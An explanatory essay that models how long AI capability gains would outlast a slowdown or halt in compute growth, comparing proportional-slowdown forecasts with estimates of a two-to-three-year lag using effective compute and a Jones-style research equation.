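# How long AI capability gains would outlast a slowdown in compute growth

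## Compute, algorithms and what it means for progress to trail

For more than a decade, AI developers have used far more computing power each year than the year before, and their systems have improved at the same time. Forecasters disagree about when AI progress would slow, and by how much, if computing power stopped growing.

Growth in computing power has not yet slowed. According to *AI scaling*, a running collection of data from the research institute Epoch AI, the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5x a year since 2024. But money and chip factory capacity limit how long growth can continue at anything like this pace. *What's going on with AI progress and trends?* (2025), from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, puts the likely slowdown at around 2029. Some years earlier, CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, concluded that better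 hardware and algorithms would keep progress going but were "unlikely to fully offset a slowdown" in the growth of computing power. CSET did not say how soon progress would slow, which depends on what exactly stops growing.

### Compute and algorithms

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP (floating-point operations), that a developer uses to train one model. It is the product of the number of chips, their peak speed, the share of that speed the developer uses, and the length of the run. *Slowdown After 2028*, an online essay on the future of compute growth, assumes that the largest models of 2024 were trained on 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, each capable of about 10^15 operations a second, running at 40% of their peak for three and a half months. That comes to about 3.7 × 10^26 operations.

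Experiment compute is the compute a laboratory uses for research experiments. Research compute is experiment compute plus the compute used for the final training runs of released models, and it excludes the chips that serve paying users. Final runs make up much less than half of research compute. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research compute in 2024, of which 9.6% went to final training runs. For two Chinese companies that disclosed their spending when they went public, the shares were 22.6% (MiniMax) and 12.3% (Z.ai). The remainder is not all experiments in the narrow sense, because it also covers work such as generating synthetic data and training models that are never released. These figures are shares of spending. Final runs probably account for a larger share of the operations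 performed, because experiments leave chips idle more often.

Algorithmic progress means improvements in methods, data and code that give more capability from the same training compute. (Epoch AI prefers "software progress" in its newsletter, because better data may account for most of it.) Researchers usually express it as a saving: if a new technique reaches the old result with a third of the operations, it is worth a factor of three. This makes it possible to put compute and algorithms on one scale:

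effective compute = training compute × gain from algorithmic progress since a reference date

If a laboratory trains a model with 10^26 operations, using methods nine times as efficient as those of the reference date, the model's effective compute is 9 × 10^26 operations. The older methods would have needed that many operations to match it.

If training compute grows 3.5x a year and algorithms improve 3x a year, which are convenient working rates, effective compute grows 10.5x a year. Because growth factors multiply, their logarithms add, so the two contributions can be compared in orders of magnitude (factors of ten). Training compute contributes 0.54 a year and algorithms 0.48, for a total of 1.02. By this measure, a bit more than half of progress comes from bigger training runs.

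Both rates are disputed. The 3.5x is Redwood Research's guess at the future trend. It is below the 4.5x that Epoch AI measured for the past, partly because developers had been lengthening their training runs and probably won't continue to. The 3x is an Epoch AI estimate of how fast the compute needed to predict text with a given accuracy has fallen. Redwood Research thinks the rate is closer to 4.5x for the tasks people care about, and the Epoch AI newsletter gives a guess of 10x, with an 80% interval from 2x to 50x. If algorithms improve 10x a year, growth in training compute accounts for only about a third of progress.

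Effective compute is also a simplification, since it treats an algorithmic gain as a fixed multiplier. Some improvements are scale-dependent, meaning their benefit grows with the amount of training compute. A laboratory that stops building larger models therefore stops getting part of the gain, even from techniques it already has. Statistics on algorithmic progress can seem to show a steady flow of new ideas when the gains come from using the same few ideas at larger and larger scale.

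The split between 0.54 and 0.48 does not settle what would happen in a halt in compute growth either, because compute also feeds the algorithmic half. Research effort, the combined input to algorithmic research, comes from experiment compute and labour, so a halt would hold down one of its two ingredients. An older Epoch AI essay, *A compute-based framework for thinking about the future of AI*, describes three possible sources of algorithmic progress: theoretical insights that researchers can use straight away, ideas that only begin to work on large enough hardware, and large numbers of experiments to find out which ideas are any good. The essay leans towards hardware as the underlying driver, because algorithms have contributed about as much as hardware in fields as different as chess engines and logic solvers, and theoretical insight alone would not explain that coincidence. Its author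 recommends holding this conclusion only tentatively.

### A lower level, slower growth and a complete halt

Much of the disagreement about "a slowdown" begins with people who have different events in mind.

Suppose a laboratory loses half its chips in a fire, then goes back to growing its compute 3.5x a year. The fire has lowered its level of compute without changing the growth rate. If its algorithms keep improving throughout, the fire sets it back about three and a half months, and afterwards it progresses as fast as before.

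When the growth rate of compute falls, the gap from the old trend widens every year. The slowdown is easy to miss because total compute can keep rising, as when a laboratory triples its compute one year and doubles it the next. *Slowdown After 2028* examines the case that matters most here, in which developers can no longer raise their spending on training systems. Chips still get cheaper, so the computing power a constant budget buys grows about 1.4x a year, compared with roughly 3.55x while budgets were rising. If the old rate is rounded to 3.5x, training compute after three years is about one-sixteenth of what it would have been. If algorithms somehow kept improving 3x a year, effective compute would grow 4.2x a year instead of 10.5x, which is about 60% of the old pace in orders of magnitude.

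A complete halt means no growth in training or experiment compute. Flat spending wouldn't be enough to cause one. It would take something harsher, such as a ban on new chips or a collapse in investment so deep that laboratories only replaced worn-out hardware. Effective compute would then grow only through better algorithms, by 3x a year if the halt didn't slow algorithmic progress and by less if it did.

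So "progress continues after compute slows" and "there is no progress without more compute" can both be true, because the first is about slower growth in compute and the second is about no growth at all. An estimate of the lag is hard to use unless it is clear whether it refers to a slowdown or a halt.

### From spending to measured capability

Money turns into a better score on a test by way of several steps, each of which can add time.

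Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* puts the delay between funding chips and running them at about half a year for an order of tens of thousands of chips, one to two years if a data centre has to be built, and four to five years if the order is large enough to need a new chip factory. The same delays apply when investment falls. If investors stop funding new data centres in January, the ones they paid for the previous year still open on schedule, and the laboratories' compute keeps growing for a while.

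Laboratories decide how to divide their chips between training, experiments and users, so training compute can keep growing quickly for a while after growth in the total stock slows. In late 2025 Epoch AI estimated that frontier laboratories could keep training compute growing at 5x a year for another one to two years by moving a larger fraction of their stock to training, which would leave less for experiments or users. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* describes the reverse, a period when growth in training runs slowed while data centre construction continued.

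That can leave a backlog of compute that a laboratory already has but cannot yet turn into better models. In Redwood Research's example from May 2025, OpenAI was scaling up reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and receives a reward for success, but a lack of suitable tasks held the company back. Redwood Research guessed that AI companies already had enough chips for about 30 times the reinforcement learning used to train o3, then OpenAI's strongest reasoning model. A laboratory in that position could stop buying hardware and still train more capable models for some time.

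Companies also release models some time after doing the research. Denain and Wu account for this delay by matching each company's spending to the models it released one quarter later. The final delay is measurement, which takes at least one to two weeks for the best-known test of long tasks, and some models never get a result.

Two measures are often used in this debate. One is the time horizon. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, defines this as the length of task that a model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. Task length is the time a skilled human needs for the task. The time horizon therefore measures difficulty, not how long a model can work alone, and METR regards values above 16 hours as unreliable with its current tasks.

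The Epoch Capabilities Index combines results from 41 benchmarks into one score per model, using a statistical method described in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025). The scale is arbitrary, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. But when the index came out, Epoch AI noticed that five points corresponded roughly to one doubling of METR's time horizon.

Because of these steps, a lag needs a starting point as well as a length. Two people who agree about everything that happens in a laboratory can still give lags that differ by two years if one counts from the day investors cut their budgets and the other counts from the day compute stops growing.

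### Pure delay and fade

Even with the starting point fixed, "progress trails compute by two years" can describe two quite different futures.

In a pure delay, capability follows compute at a fixed interval, so a halt in compute has its full effect on capability after that interval. A backlog can cause such a delay. For example, a laboratory might spend two years learning to use the compute it already owns, and capability would stop improving once that backlog ran out.

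In a fade, the rate of progress starts falling at once but takes years to fall far. Research with a fixed stock of chips plausibly works like this. When new chips stop arriving, researchers still have a list of promising ideas and enough hardware to test many of them. They try the best ones first, so each further gain takes more experiments than the last.

Suppose effective compute grows at 10.5x a year until compute growth halts completely, and that progress eventually stops without more compute. The second assumption is pessimistic, and it keeps the arithmetic simple. Under the pure delay, the old pace continues for exactly two years after the halt. Under the fade, the pace, in orders of magnitude per year, halves every two years.

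| Year after the halt | Gain in effective compute, two-year pure delay | Gain in effective compute, fade that halves every two years |
|---|---|---|
| First | 10.5x | 7.3x |
| Second | 10.5x | 4.1x |
| Third | none | 2.7x |
| Fourth | none | 2.0x |
| All four years | about 110x | about 160x |

After two years, the pure delay has produced a 110x gain and the fade 30x. Someone who had seen only those two years of the pure delay would conclude that compute hardly mattered, and would not expect progress to stop after that. Under the fade, progress slows from the first day, but the first year still brings about 85% of the old pace, and noisy measurements could easily hide the shortfall. The fade overtakes the pure delay during the fourth year because its progress never quite stops. In the long run it yields nearly three years' worth of progress at the old pace, compared with two for the pure delay.

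People often mix estimates of how long a slowdown takes to become noticeable with estimates of how long the rate of progress takes to halve. A reply to *Slowdown After 2028* gives one of each. Its writer expects that if compute growth slows greatly by 2029, progress will be "obviously much slower" only by about 2031 or 2032. The writer also guesses, with low confidence, that if all growth in compute and all hiring stopped at once, the rate of algorithmic progress would take two or three years to halve. Both estimates come to two or three years, but they measure different effects of different events.

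A real halt would probably combine delay and fade. At the working rates, if training compute froze and only algorithmic progress faded, growth in effective compute would immediately drop from 10.5x a year to 3x, losing more than half its pace in orders of magnitude before the fade began. Progress would therefore stay near its trend for two years only if a backlog or faster algorithmic progress made up for the lost growth in training compute.

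Published views differ on how much of either to expect. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, derive that capability grows in proportion to compute, so halving compute growth halves time horizon growth after an adjustment period of months. Redwood Research expects AI progress to slow perhaps two to three years after compute growth does. Forethought's research note *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) argues that once AI systems do AI research themselves, progress could well accelerate without additional hardware.

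## The case that progress slows in proportion to compute

Whitfill and colleagues start from two trends. From 2019 to 2025, the time horizon of leading models doubled about every seven months. Over much the same years, OpenAI's research compute grew at a steady rate, which they reconstruct from the company's tax filings and Epoch AI's data. This correlation doesn't prove much, since OpenAI's staff was growing too, so they derive the proportional link between the two trends from a theory of how compute produces capability.

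### From compute to time horizon

The theory has two equations. The first links capability to effective compute:

Y = F(AC)

Y is the 50% time horizon in minutes, C is training compute, and A is the gain from algorithmic progress, so AC is effective compute. F is the function that converts effective compute into time horizon. At this stage the authors assume only that F is smooth.

The second equation describes research:

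dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

The economist Charles Jones published an equation of this form in 1995 to explain how economies produce ideas. The left side is the speed at which algorithms improve. E is experiment compute, where Jones's version has researchers. The exponent λ (lambda) measures how much research speeds up when a laboratory runs more experiments. If λ is 1, doubling the compute doubles the speed, and if λ is 0.5, it multiplies the speed by about 1.4. The exponent β (beta) measures how quickly ideas get harder to find.

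Dividing both sides by A makes the role of β easier to see. The proportional growth rate of A then depends on E^λ / A^β. Suppose λ and β are both 0.5. A laboratory that quadruples its experiment compute doubles its rate of algorithmic progress. Once its algorithms are four times as good, however, the rate is back where it started, and the laboratory has to quadruple its experiment compute again to get the same boost. Algorithms can improve at a steady rate only if experiment compute keeps growing fast enough to offset the increasing difficulty. In the long run the two effects balance:

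growth rate of A = (λ/β) × growth rate of E

Growth rates here are measured on a logarithmic scale, so half of 3.5x a year is about 1.9x a year. Two years at 1.9x produce about as much growth as one year at 3.5x.

The remaining steps are bookkeeping. The growth rate of time horizon is the growth rate of effective compute multiplied by an elasticity, γ (gamma), which is the percentage gain in time horizon from 1% more effective compute. The growth rate of effective compute is the growth rate of C plus that of A, and the previous result replaces the growth of A with the growth of E. If training and experiments each take a fixed share of research compute, then C and E both grow at the same rate as research compute, which gives

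growth rate of Y = γ × (1 + λ/β) × growth rate of research compute

Time horizon growth is proportional to compute growth only if γ stays constant. The case for a constant γ rests on the two trends, because if time horizon and compute both grew at constant rates, γ must have been constant too. A constant γ makes F a power law, so each tenfold increase in effective compute multiplies time horizon by the same factor.

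Suppose research compute grows 3.5x a year, λ/β is 1, and γ is about 0.454, the paper's estimate. Training compute and algorithms then each grow 3.5x a year, effective compute grows about 12x, and time horizon doubles every 7.3 months, close to the historical trend. If compute growth halves, training compute and algorithms each grow 1.9x a year, and the doubling time becomes 14.6 months. Progress slows because both training runs and experiments grow more slowly.

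If budgets stayed flat, compute would still grow 1.4x a year. In Whitfill and colleagues' model, progress would then continue at about 27% of its old pace, compared with about 60% if the compute slowdown did not affect algorithmic progress. If compute stopped growing altogether, the growth rate of time horizon would tend towards zero.

### Why distant milestones slip further

A model with a time horizon of 16 hours is 3.4 doublings short of a work-month (167 hours). If the horizon doubles every four months, as several recent estimates suggest, AI systems would reach a one-work-month horizon in 13.5 months. If the growth rate of compute halved today and progress immediately slowed in proportion, it would take 27 months.

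The delay depends on how much of the journey falls after the slowdown. Suppose compute growth halves at the start of 2028. A milestone due at the start of 2029 arrives a year late, while one due at the start of 2032 arrives four years late, because the slow period covers four years' worth of the old progress. In general,

delay = time from the slowdown to the original date × (old growth rate / new growth rate − 1)

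Requiring higher reliability also leaves more of the remaining progress to the years of slower compute growth. A model's 80% time horizon is shorter than its 50% time horizon, so models reach month-long tasks later at 80% reliability than at 50%.

A slowdown in compute would also widen the gaps in calendar time between what AI systems do well and what they do badly, even if the gaps in capability stayed the same. Most of METR's tasks involve software and research. METR (2026) mentions a follow-up study in which time horizons for visual computer use were 40 to 100 times lower, or about five to seven doublings behind. If that gap stayed the same, visual computer use would trail software by around two years at a four-month doubling time. At half the growth rate, the doubling time would be eight months and the lag would be around four years.

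Slower growth also makes uncertainty in the measurements matter more. METR estimates that the historical measurements could be off by about a factor of two in either direction, and by more for recent models. A factor of two is one doubling, which takes four months on the fast trend and eight months after growth halves.

### The check on Llama and Qwen

If F is a power law, models built with the same algorithms should fall on a straight line when time horizon is plotted against training compute on logarithmic scales, and the line for each set of algorithms should have the same slope. Whitfill and colleagues tested this on two families of open models, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. Each family comes in several sizes, all built with nearly the same methods.

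The authors inferred most of the time horizons from benchmark scores. They also ran the Llama models directly on METR's tasks, but less carefully than METR normally would, and they recommend giving those results less weight. Together, these gave 30 data points covering about four orders of magnitude of training compute. They fitted a single slope to all the points but let each combination of model family and benchmark have its own starting level. The shared slope explained about 91% of the variation that remained after allowing for those starting levels (R² = 0.906).

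The lines do level off somewhat at the top. One possible reason is that Meta trained the 8-billion-parameter and 405-billion-parameter Llama models on the same text, so the largest model had too little data to make full use of its size. Effective compute corrects for this. It is the least compute that could have reached each model's accuracy at predicting text, calculated with a published formula known as the Chinchilla scaling law. With effective compute, the R² rose to 0.949. The slope is the elasticity of about 0.454, so ten times the effective compute gives 2.8 times the time horizon, and doubling the time horizon takes about 4.6 times the effective compute.

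Whitfill and colleagues describe this as broadly consistent with their theory but not decisive, partly because it covers only two families. A more basic limitation is that the check tests only one of the two equations, the one that relates time horizon to training compute when algorithms stay fixed. It doesn't test the more controversial one, which relates algorithmic progress to experiment compute. Someone who believed that algorithms would improve 3x a year however many chips a laboratory had would predict the same straight lines.

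The levelling off may also be real. Allowing the slope to fall as compute increases improves the fit further, to 0.972. It also lengthens the forecast delay to week-long tasks from two years to seven, because each doubling of time horizon then needs more compute than the last, so more of the doublings come after the slowdown. The delays in the main forecast are therefore too short if returns to compute diminish in this way, and too long if returns increase.

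### The forecast and the spending plans behind it

To derive dates from the theory, Whitfill and colleagues estimated future compute using OpenAI's own projections of its compute spending up to 2030. They took these from a September 2025 article by The Information with the headline figure of $350 billion. They assumed that the computing power a dollar buys would keep rising at its 2018–2025 rate, and that compute would keep growing after 2030 at its 2029–2030 rate. Under these assumptions, OpenAI's research compute grows at close to its historical rate until about 2028 and more slowly after that.

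AI systems would then first complete month-long tasks at 50% reliability in 2033, instead of 2029 on the old trend. At 80% reliability, the delay is seven years. The 50% milestone was due only a year or two after the slowdown in compute growth, so a four-year delay implies that time horizon would grow at roughly a fifth to a third of its old rate. That is close to the 27% that a flat budget would give.

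The authors call the scenario "primarily illustrative", and the spending figures have changed a lot since. In early September 2025, Fortune (2025) reported a projection that OpenAI's computing costs would exceed $150 billion from 2025 through 2030. The Decoder's *OpenAI adds $111 billion to its cash burn forecast* later reported a plan to spend $665 billion on training and running models by 2030, including nearly $440 billion for training. The totals may not cover exactly the same costs, but projected spending has clearly risen.

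Even with a larger compute budget, progress in the forecast slows when compute growth slows, but the larger budget can move the dates a long way. OpenAI's research compute and time horizon have grown at almost the same rate, so having twice as much research compute in 2030 as in the old plan would add about one doubling of time horizon. A doubling takes seven months on the historical trend but two or three years in the slow years of the forecast, so the extra compute would bring month-long tasks forward from 2033 to around 2030 or 2031. The 2033 date is therefore much less reliable than the proportional rule used to calculate it. The forecast has a public web app that converts any compute path into time horizons, so anyone who expects higher spending can redo the calculation.

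### Steady trends, fixed shares and instant effects

One of the stylised facts behind the model looks less certain than it did in 2025. Compute has grown fairly steadily. Figures from OpenAI's finance chief, reported by Tom's Hardware, show the company's computing capacity rising from 0.2 gigawatts in 2023 to 0.6 in 2024 and 1.9 in 2025, or about threefold each year. These figures measure electrical power and include chips that serve users. Time horizons, however, have recently grown faster than the seven-month trend. Asked about this in the Latent Space podcast interview *METR’s Joel Becker on exponential Time Horizon Evals, Threat Models*, Becker, one of the model's three authors, said he had believed in the trend but the results for Claude Opus 4.5 were "falsifying" it in some way, although the cause might lie partly in how hard METR's tasks are at different lengths.

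If time horizons began growing faster without a matching increase in compute growth, the ratio between the two growth rates is not constant, and something outside the model is contributing. This undermines the model's predicted dates more than its basic mechanism, because capability growth could still halve when compute growth halves, starting from a faster rate.

The model also assumes that training and experiments take fixed shares of research compute. In an appendix, Whitfill and colleagues show that the result holds with changing shares if an extra dollar is about equally valuable in either use. They consider this plausible, but their own figures don't fit it well. They put training at a tenth of research compute and λ/β at about 0.95, which would mean that laboratories spend far too little on training. If those figures are right, a laboratory could soften a slowdown by moving chips from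 experiments to training. Raising training's share from 10% to 50% would multiply training compute by five but eventually reduce algorithmic progress. The net gain would be worth about five months of progress at the old pace. A laboratory can make that move only once, so it delays the slowdown without changing the eventual growth rate.

The equations describe the rate at which progress eventually settles after compute growth changes, but the forecast applies that rate as soon as compute growth slows. The authors justify this by noting that the adjustment has a half-life of months while compute is growing fast. They concede in a footnote that "there must be some delay" between getting compute and having deployed models, if only because training takes time. The proportional result is therefore an estimate of how much progress slows, and someone who expects a two-year lag can accept the whole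 model and move its slow period two years later.

### What happens when researchers count

The most questionable assumption is that experiment compute is the only input to algorithmic research. It leaves out the people who think of the experiments and excludes a software-only singularity, in which AI systems improve AI software faster and faster without more hardware. Becker (2025), in *Long Tasks and Experienced Open Source Dev Productivity*, called the underlying premise a "very contestable but standard assumption from economics" and limited the model to the period before any such singularity.

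Another appendix models research effort as a weighted combination of experiment compute and human labour, with weights that add up to one. It uses an estimate for OpenAI that gives labour a weight of about 0.67, and it assumes the company's staff grows 1.6x a year. If compute growth halves while hiring continues, time horizon growth in this model falls by about 45% instead of 50%. At a starting rate of 3.5x a year for compute, the same formula gives 42%. If hiring slows along with compute, which is likely when both depend on the same investors, the fall is again 50%.

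The estimate gives labour twice the weight of compute in research, but labour changes the answer little because staff numbers have grown much more slowly than compute and so have contributed less to growth. The conclusion would fail if the supply of research labour started growing as fast as compute has, which AI systems that do research could bring about. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), the paper that introduced the time horizon, METR's researchers thought substantial automation of AI research likely once time horizons reach tens of hours. Time horizons would pass through that range on the way from 16 hours to a work-month, so the forecasting model's key assumption could fail partway through its forecast.

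### Erdil's argument that algorithms follow compute

Ege Erdil, a former Epoch AI researcher, reaches a similar conclusion without equations in *The case for multi-decade AI timelines* (2025). He argues that researchers need compute for experiments to discover the most important software innovations, and that these innovations also seem to work only at large scale. He therefore sees no reason to expect software progress to continue "at anything like current rates" if growth in compute stalls.

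The first claim is the idea behind the Jones equation with compute as its input. The second goes further than Whitfill and colleagues' model, which treats every algorithmic gain as a fixed multiplier. If many improvements are scale-dependent, the model understates the slowdown. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) provides some evidence for this. It attributes most of the efficiency gains it accounts for to one scale-dependent change, the move from an older language model design called the LSTM to the Transformer, which today's models use.

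Erdil expanded on the first claim in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He said that more chips let researchers run more and larger experiments, and that the results suggest ideas nobody would have thought of before. He argued that someone guessing 10 or 15 years ago which innovations would matter now would probably not even have considered the right kind, because researchers learned so much of what they know by working with abundant compute.

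Tamay Besiroglu, who took part in the same interview, supplied most of the evidence. In traditional software, efficiency has improved about 30% a year, roughly in line with hardware. AI software followed the same pattern until the deep learning era, then sped up when compute growth did. New algorithms tend to come from laboratories with many chips rather than universities with few. Several major advances also made better use of hardware. The Transformer, for example, allowed more of the work to run in parallel.

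Patel objected that compute growth and algorithmic progress could occur together without one causing the other, and that OpenAI had once overtaken Google DeepMind with much less compute. Erdil replied that compute and good research are complements and either can be the bottleneck, so a badly run laboratory can waste its chips and lose to a smaller rival. This explains the OpenAI example, but it also makes the theory hard to test by comparing companies, since almost any ranking fits it.

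Patel based his more specific objection on a survey in which AI researchers estimated how much progress they would make with one-thirtieth of their compute. By his account, they estimated about a third as much as normal, which suggests that compute matters far less than the proportional model implies. But the survey concerned a one-time cut, and keeping a third of the old speed after such a cut corresponds to a λ of about 0.32. The long-run effect of slower compute growth depends on λ/β, so a λ that low is compatible with full proportionality if β is similarly low. A low λ does imply a slower adjustment. Erdil also cautioned that a researcher who imagines losing compute still benefits from discoveries at laboratories that kept theirs. No one has observed the effect of a 30-fold cut across the whole industry.

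He describes his arguments against a software-only singularity, including this one, as "not very strong". He gives about a 10% chance that within a decade algorithmic progress speeds up tenfold for at least a few months while the stock of compute at most doubles.

### The reply that effort would move to algorithms

Even if algorithms have improved in step with compute in the past, laboratories might respond to a slowdown by putting more effort into algorithms. Companies have less reason to make algorithms more efficient when buying chips is the easiest way to get a better model. Once chips become scarce, companies can put the money they would have spent on them into researchers, data and engineering. METR's researchers made this argument in the paper that introduced the time horizon. They wrote that limits on compute would slow the growth of time horizons "somewhat", and that more investment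 in algorithms would partly make up for it.

The strength of this reply depends on why compute growth slowed. If chip factories or power plants can't keep up, laboratories have money left over for researchers, and the reply is strong. If investors have lost patience, the budget for researchers shrinks too. Becker thinks money is the more likely constraint, which favours the pessimistic case.

The appendix that includes labour also gives a rough idea of how much hiring could achieve. The table uses that appendix's weights and assumes that, before the slowdown, compute was growing 3.5x a year and staff 1.6x a year. Each figure is the pace of time horizon growth once it settles after the slowdown, as a share of the pace before.

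| Growth in compute after the slowdown | Compute is the only research input | Staff keeps growing 1.6x a year | Staff growth rises to 2.5x a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.9x a year (growth rate halved) | 50% | 58% | 72% |
| 1.4x a year (flat budget) | 27% | 38% | 53% |
| None | 0% | 15% | 30% |

Faster hiring recovers a good part of the loss, so METR's "partly" seems about right. The calculation is generous, because it treats every new employee as being as useful as the existing ones. Even so, a laboratory would have to increase its staff almost sixfold every year to cancel out a halving of compute growth. A company that started with 1,000 researchers would have about 200,000 after three years. Recruitment could not plausibly sustain that growth, so AI systems would have to do most of the additional research for the reply to work in full.

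## The case for a delay of two to three years

The model by Whitfill and colleagues gives the pace at which AI progress settles after compute growth changes, but it gives little indication of how long that takes. In May 2025, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research guessed that AI progress would slow "maybe 2-3 years?" after compute growth does. If compute growth slows around 2029, as he expected, progress would stay fairly close to its old pace into the early 2030s.

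Greenblatt's essay refers to a discussion elsewhere for the reasons. This is probably his own reply to Vladimir Nesov's *Slowdown After 2028*, since the reply gives a similar figure and explains it. According to the reply, developers need time to learn how to carry out much larger training runs, and research on an unchanged stock of chips runs into diminishing returns only slowly.

The reply estimates only the effects of losing compute growth. It sets aside the fact that a slowdown in compute growth would also be evidence about AI. For example, investors may have stopped paying because new models disappointed them, in which case progress had begun to slow before spending did.

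### Mastering bigger runs and using up ideas

According to the reply, a developer that moves to a much bigger training run has to build the infrastructure, avoid mistakes that spoil the run, and find enough data. Suppose this takes two years for each new generation of chips. The models released in 2030 then make full use of 2028's chips, and the only effect of the lag is that a slowdown beginning in 2029 reaches the models in 2031. Laboratories certainly prepare carefully for large runs. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* quotes Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, as saying that experiments are essential before a long and costly run because a laboratory wants to be sure it has the right algorithm. But this preparation could take six months as easily as two years.

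The second part of the argument is that research would gradually slow if the stock of chips stayed fixed. Part of the reply is that companies would adapt. A company that keeps multiplying its chips and staff has little time to learn to use them well. If growth stopped, it could get more out of the chips and staff it had.

The Chinese company DeepSeek gives some idea of what adaptation can achieve. Export controls limited its access to the best chips. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* reports that the final training run of its V3 model took about 2.8 million chip-hours, compared with about 30.8 million hours on more powerful chips for Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model. DeepSeek made up for the difference by changing the model's architecture and using less precise arithmetic that takes less compute. This gives Greenblatt's view limited support. DeepSeek could learn from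 laboratories that had more chips, which nobody could do if compute stopped growing everywhere. Epoch AI also notes that the innovations that helped DeepSeek most work best at large scale. Nor does the example show how long a company can keep improving when its compute stays the same.

The reply's prediction of an obvious slowdown by 2031 or 2032 depends on how long developers take to master larger training runs, how quickly research fades, and how large a slowdown has to be before people notice it. Its other estimate is that algorithmic progress would take two or three years to halve if compute growth and hiring both stopped. That estimate doesn't involve larger training runs, so it can be tested with the equation that Whitfill and colleagues use.

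### The fade in Jones's equation

Dividing Jones's equation by A showed that the growth rate of algorithms is proportional to E^λ / A^β. Call this growth rate g, and call the growth rate of experiment compute g_E. Taking logarithms and differentiating gives the speed at which g itself changes:

dg/dt = g × (λ × g_E − β × g)

Growth rates here are natural logarithms, so 3x a year counts as ln 3, or about 1.10. The first term in the brackets raises g as new chips arrive, and the second lowers it as ideas get harder to find. When the two are equal, g stays constant at (λ/β) × g_E, the steady rate that Whitfill and colleagues use.

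If experiment compute suddenly stops growing, the push disappears and the drag remains:

dg/dt = −β × g²

The drag weakens as g falls, because a laboratory that makes discoveries more slowly also uses up the easy ones more slowly. Starting from a rate g₀, the solution is g₀ / (1 + β × g₀ × t), where t is the number of years since the halt. Before the halt the push and the drag were equal, so β × g₀ can be replaced by λ × g_E, with g_E the growth rate of experiment compute before the halt:

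g(t) = g₀ / (1 + λ × g_E × t)

The rate of algorithmic progress therefore halves after 1 / (λ × g_E) years. β, which measures how quickly ideas get harder to find, drops out because the old growth rate of compute already reflects it. If progress was steady while compute grew 3x a year, ideas must have been getting harder to find just fast enough to cancel the benefit of the added compute.

If experiment compute was growing 3x a year before the halt, the rate of algorithmic progress takes 0.9 years to halve when λ is 1 and 2.3 years when λ is 0.4. A λ of 0.4 means that a laboratory with ten times the experiment compute does research about 2.5 times as fast. This table gives the remaining rate as a share of the rate before the halt.

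| Years after the halt | λ = 1 | λ = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48% | 69% |
| 2 | 31% | 53% |
| 3 | 23% | 43% |
| 5 | 15% | 31% |
| 10 | 8% | 19% |

Greenblatt's guess of two or three years is about what the equation gives for a λ of 0.3 to 0.45, without any other special assumption about AI research.

The rate of algorithmic progress falls more slowly over time. With λ at 0.4, the first halving takes 2.3 years, the second takes another 4.6, and the third takes another 9.1. Expecting every halving to take as long as the first would therefore underestimate later progress. The total gain is still small by past standards. If algorithms had been improving 3x a year before the halt, they would improve by a factor of about 68 in the ten years after it, compared with about 59,000 on the old trend. That is nearly four years of progress at the old rate. With λ at 1, the ten-year gain is only 12x.

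The equation sets no limit on how far algorithms can improve on fixed hardware, though real algorithms may well have one. Greenblatt suspects that reaching an existing level of capability with less compute is easier at first than pushing the frontier forward, but that those gains run out sooner.

His estimate also assumes that hiring stops. If labour contributes to research as well as compute, the same derivation works with λ × g_E replaced by the growth rate of total research effort, measured by how much it speeds up research on ideas of a given difficulty. If both inputs stop growing, algorithmic progress halves after a time equal to one divided by that growth rate. For this to take two to three years, research effort must have been growing between 1.4x and 1.65x a year, much slower than compute alone has grown.

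### Why Whitfill and colleagues expect months

The half-life of months that Whitfill and colleagues give for the adjustment comes from the same equation. They expect it to be only slightly longer when compute slows. It measures how fast the rate of progress approaches a new steady value. Close to that value, half of the remaining gap disappears every

ln 2 / (λ × g_E) years

where g_E is now the growth rate of experiment compute after the change. If experiment compute keeps growing around 3x a year and λ is 1, this is under eight months. If λ is 0.4, it is 19 months. It also gets longer as growth slows, because the push from new chips is weaker. At 1.4x a year, roughly what a flat budget would buy, it is two years even with λ at 1.

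That formula holds only when the rate of progress is close to its new steady value. After a sharp slowdown, the rate starts well above that value and falls faster at first than the formula implies. Solving the equation exactly gives the time until half of the eventual fall has happened. The figures below assume experiment compute was growing 3x a year before the change.

| Growth in experiment compute afterwards | λ = 1 | λ = 0.4 |
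|---|---|---|
| 1.7x a year (growth rate halved) | 9 months | 22 months |
| 1.4x a year (flat budget) | 10 months | 24 months |
| None | 11 months | 27 months |

The severity of the slowdown, which varies down the table, adds only a few months, while the change in λ across the table multiplies the time by two and a half. By this measure, λ accounts for most of the gap between "months" and "two or three years".

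The disagreement is therefore mainly about timing. Whitfill and colleagues' forecast depends on λ and β only through the ratio λ/β. Someone could accept that halving compute growth eventually halves the growth of time horizons, and still expect algorithmic progress to take two years to slow halfway to its new rate.

The paper's own appendix on labour also points to a delay of more than a few months. Its labour figures imply that research effort grows about 2x a year, assuming experiment compute grows 3x a year and λ is 1. If both inputs stopped growing, the pace of algorithmic progress would halve after about a year and a half. A lower λ would bring the delay into Greenblatt's range.

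### Guesses about λ

The value of 0.4 in the AI Futures Model, a forecasting model, comes from interviews and surveys of AI researchers. The survey that Dwarkesh Patel described in his interview with Erdil implied about 0.32, which would lengthen the halving time to 2.8 years. Both are close to Greenblatt's estimate. But all of this is expert opinion, and Greenblatt probably drew on the same sort of impressions as the survey respondents, so the agreement is weaker confirmation than three separate measurements would be.

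Erdil's objection to such surveys is that researchers would still benefit from discoveries at other laboratories. This suggests that these values are too low for a halt across the industry. If λ for the whole industry were 0.7, for example, algorithmic progress would halve in 1.3 years.

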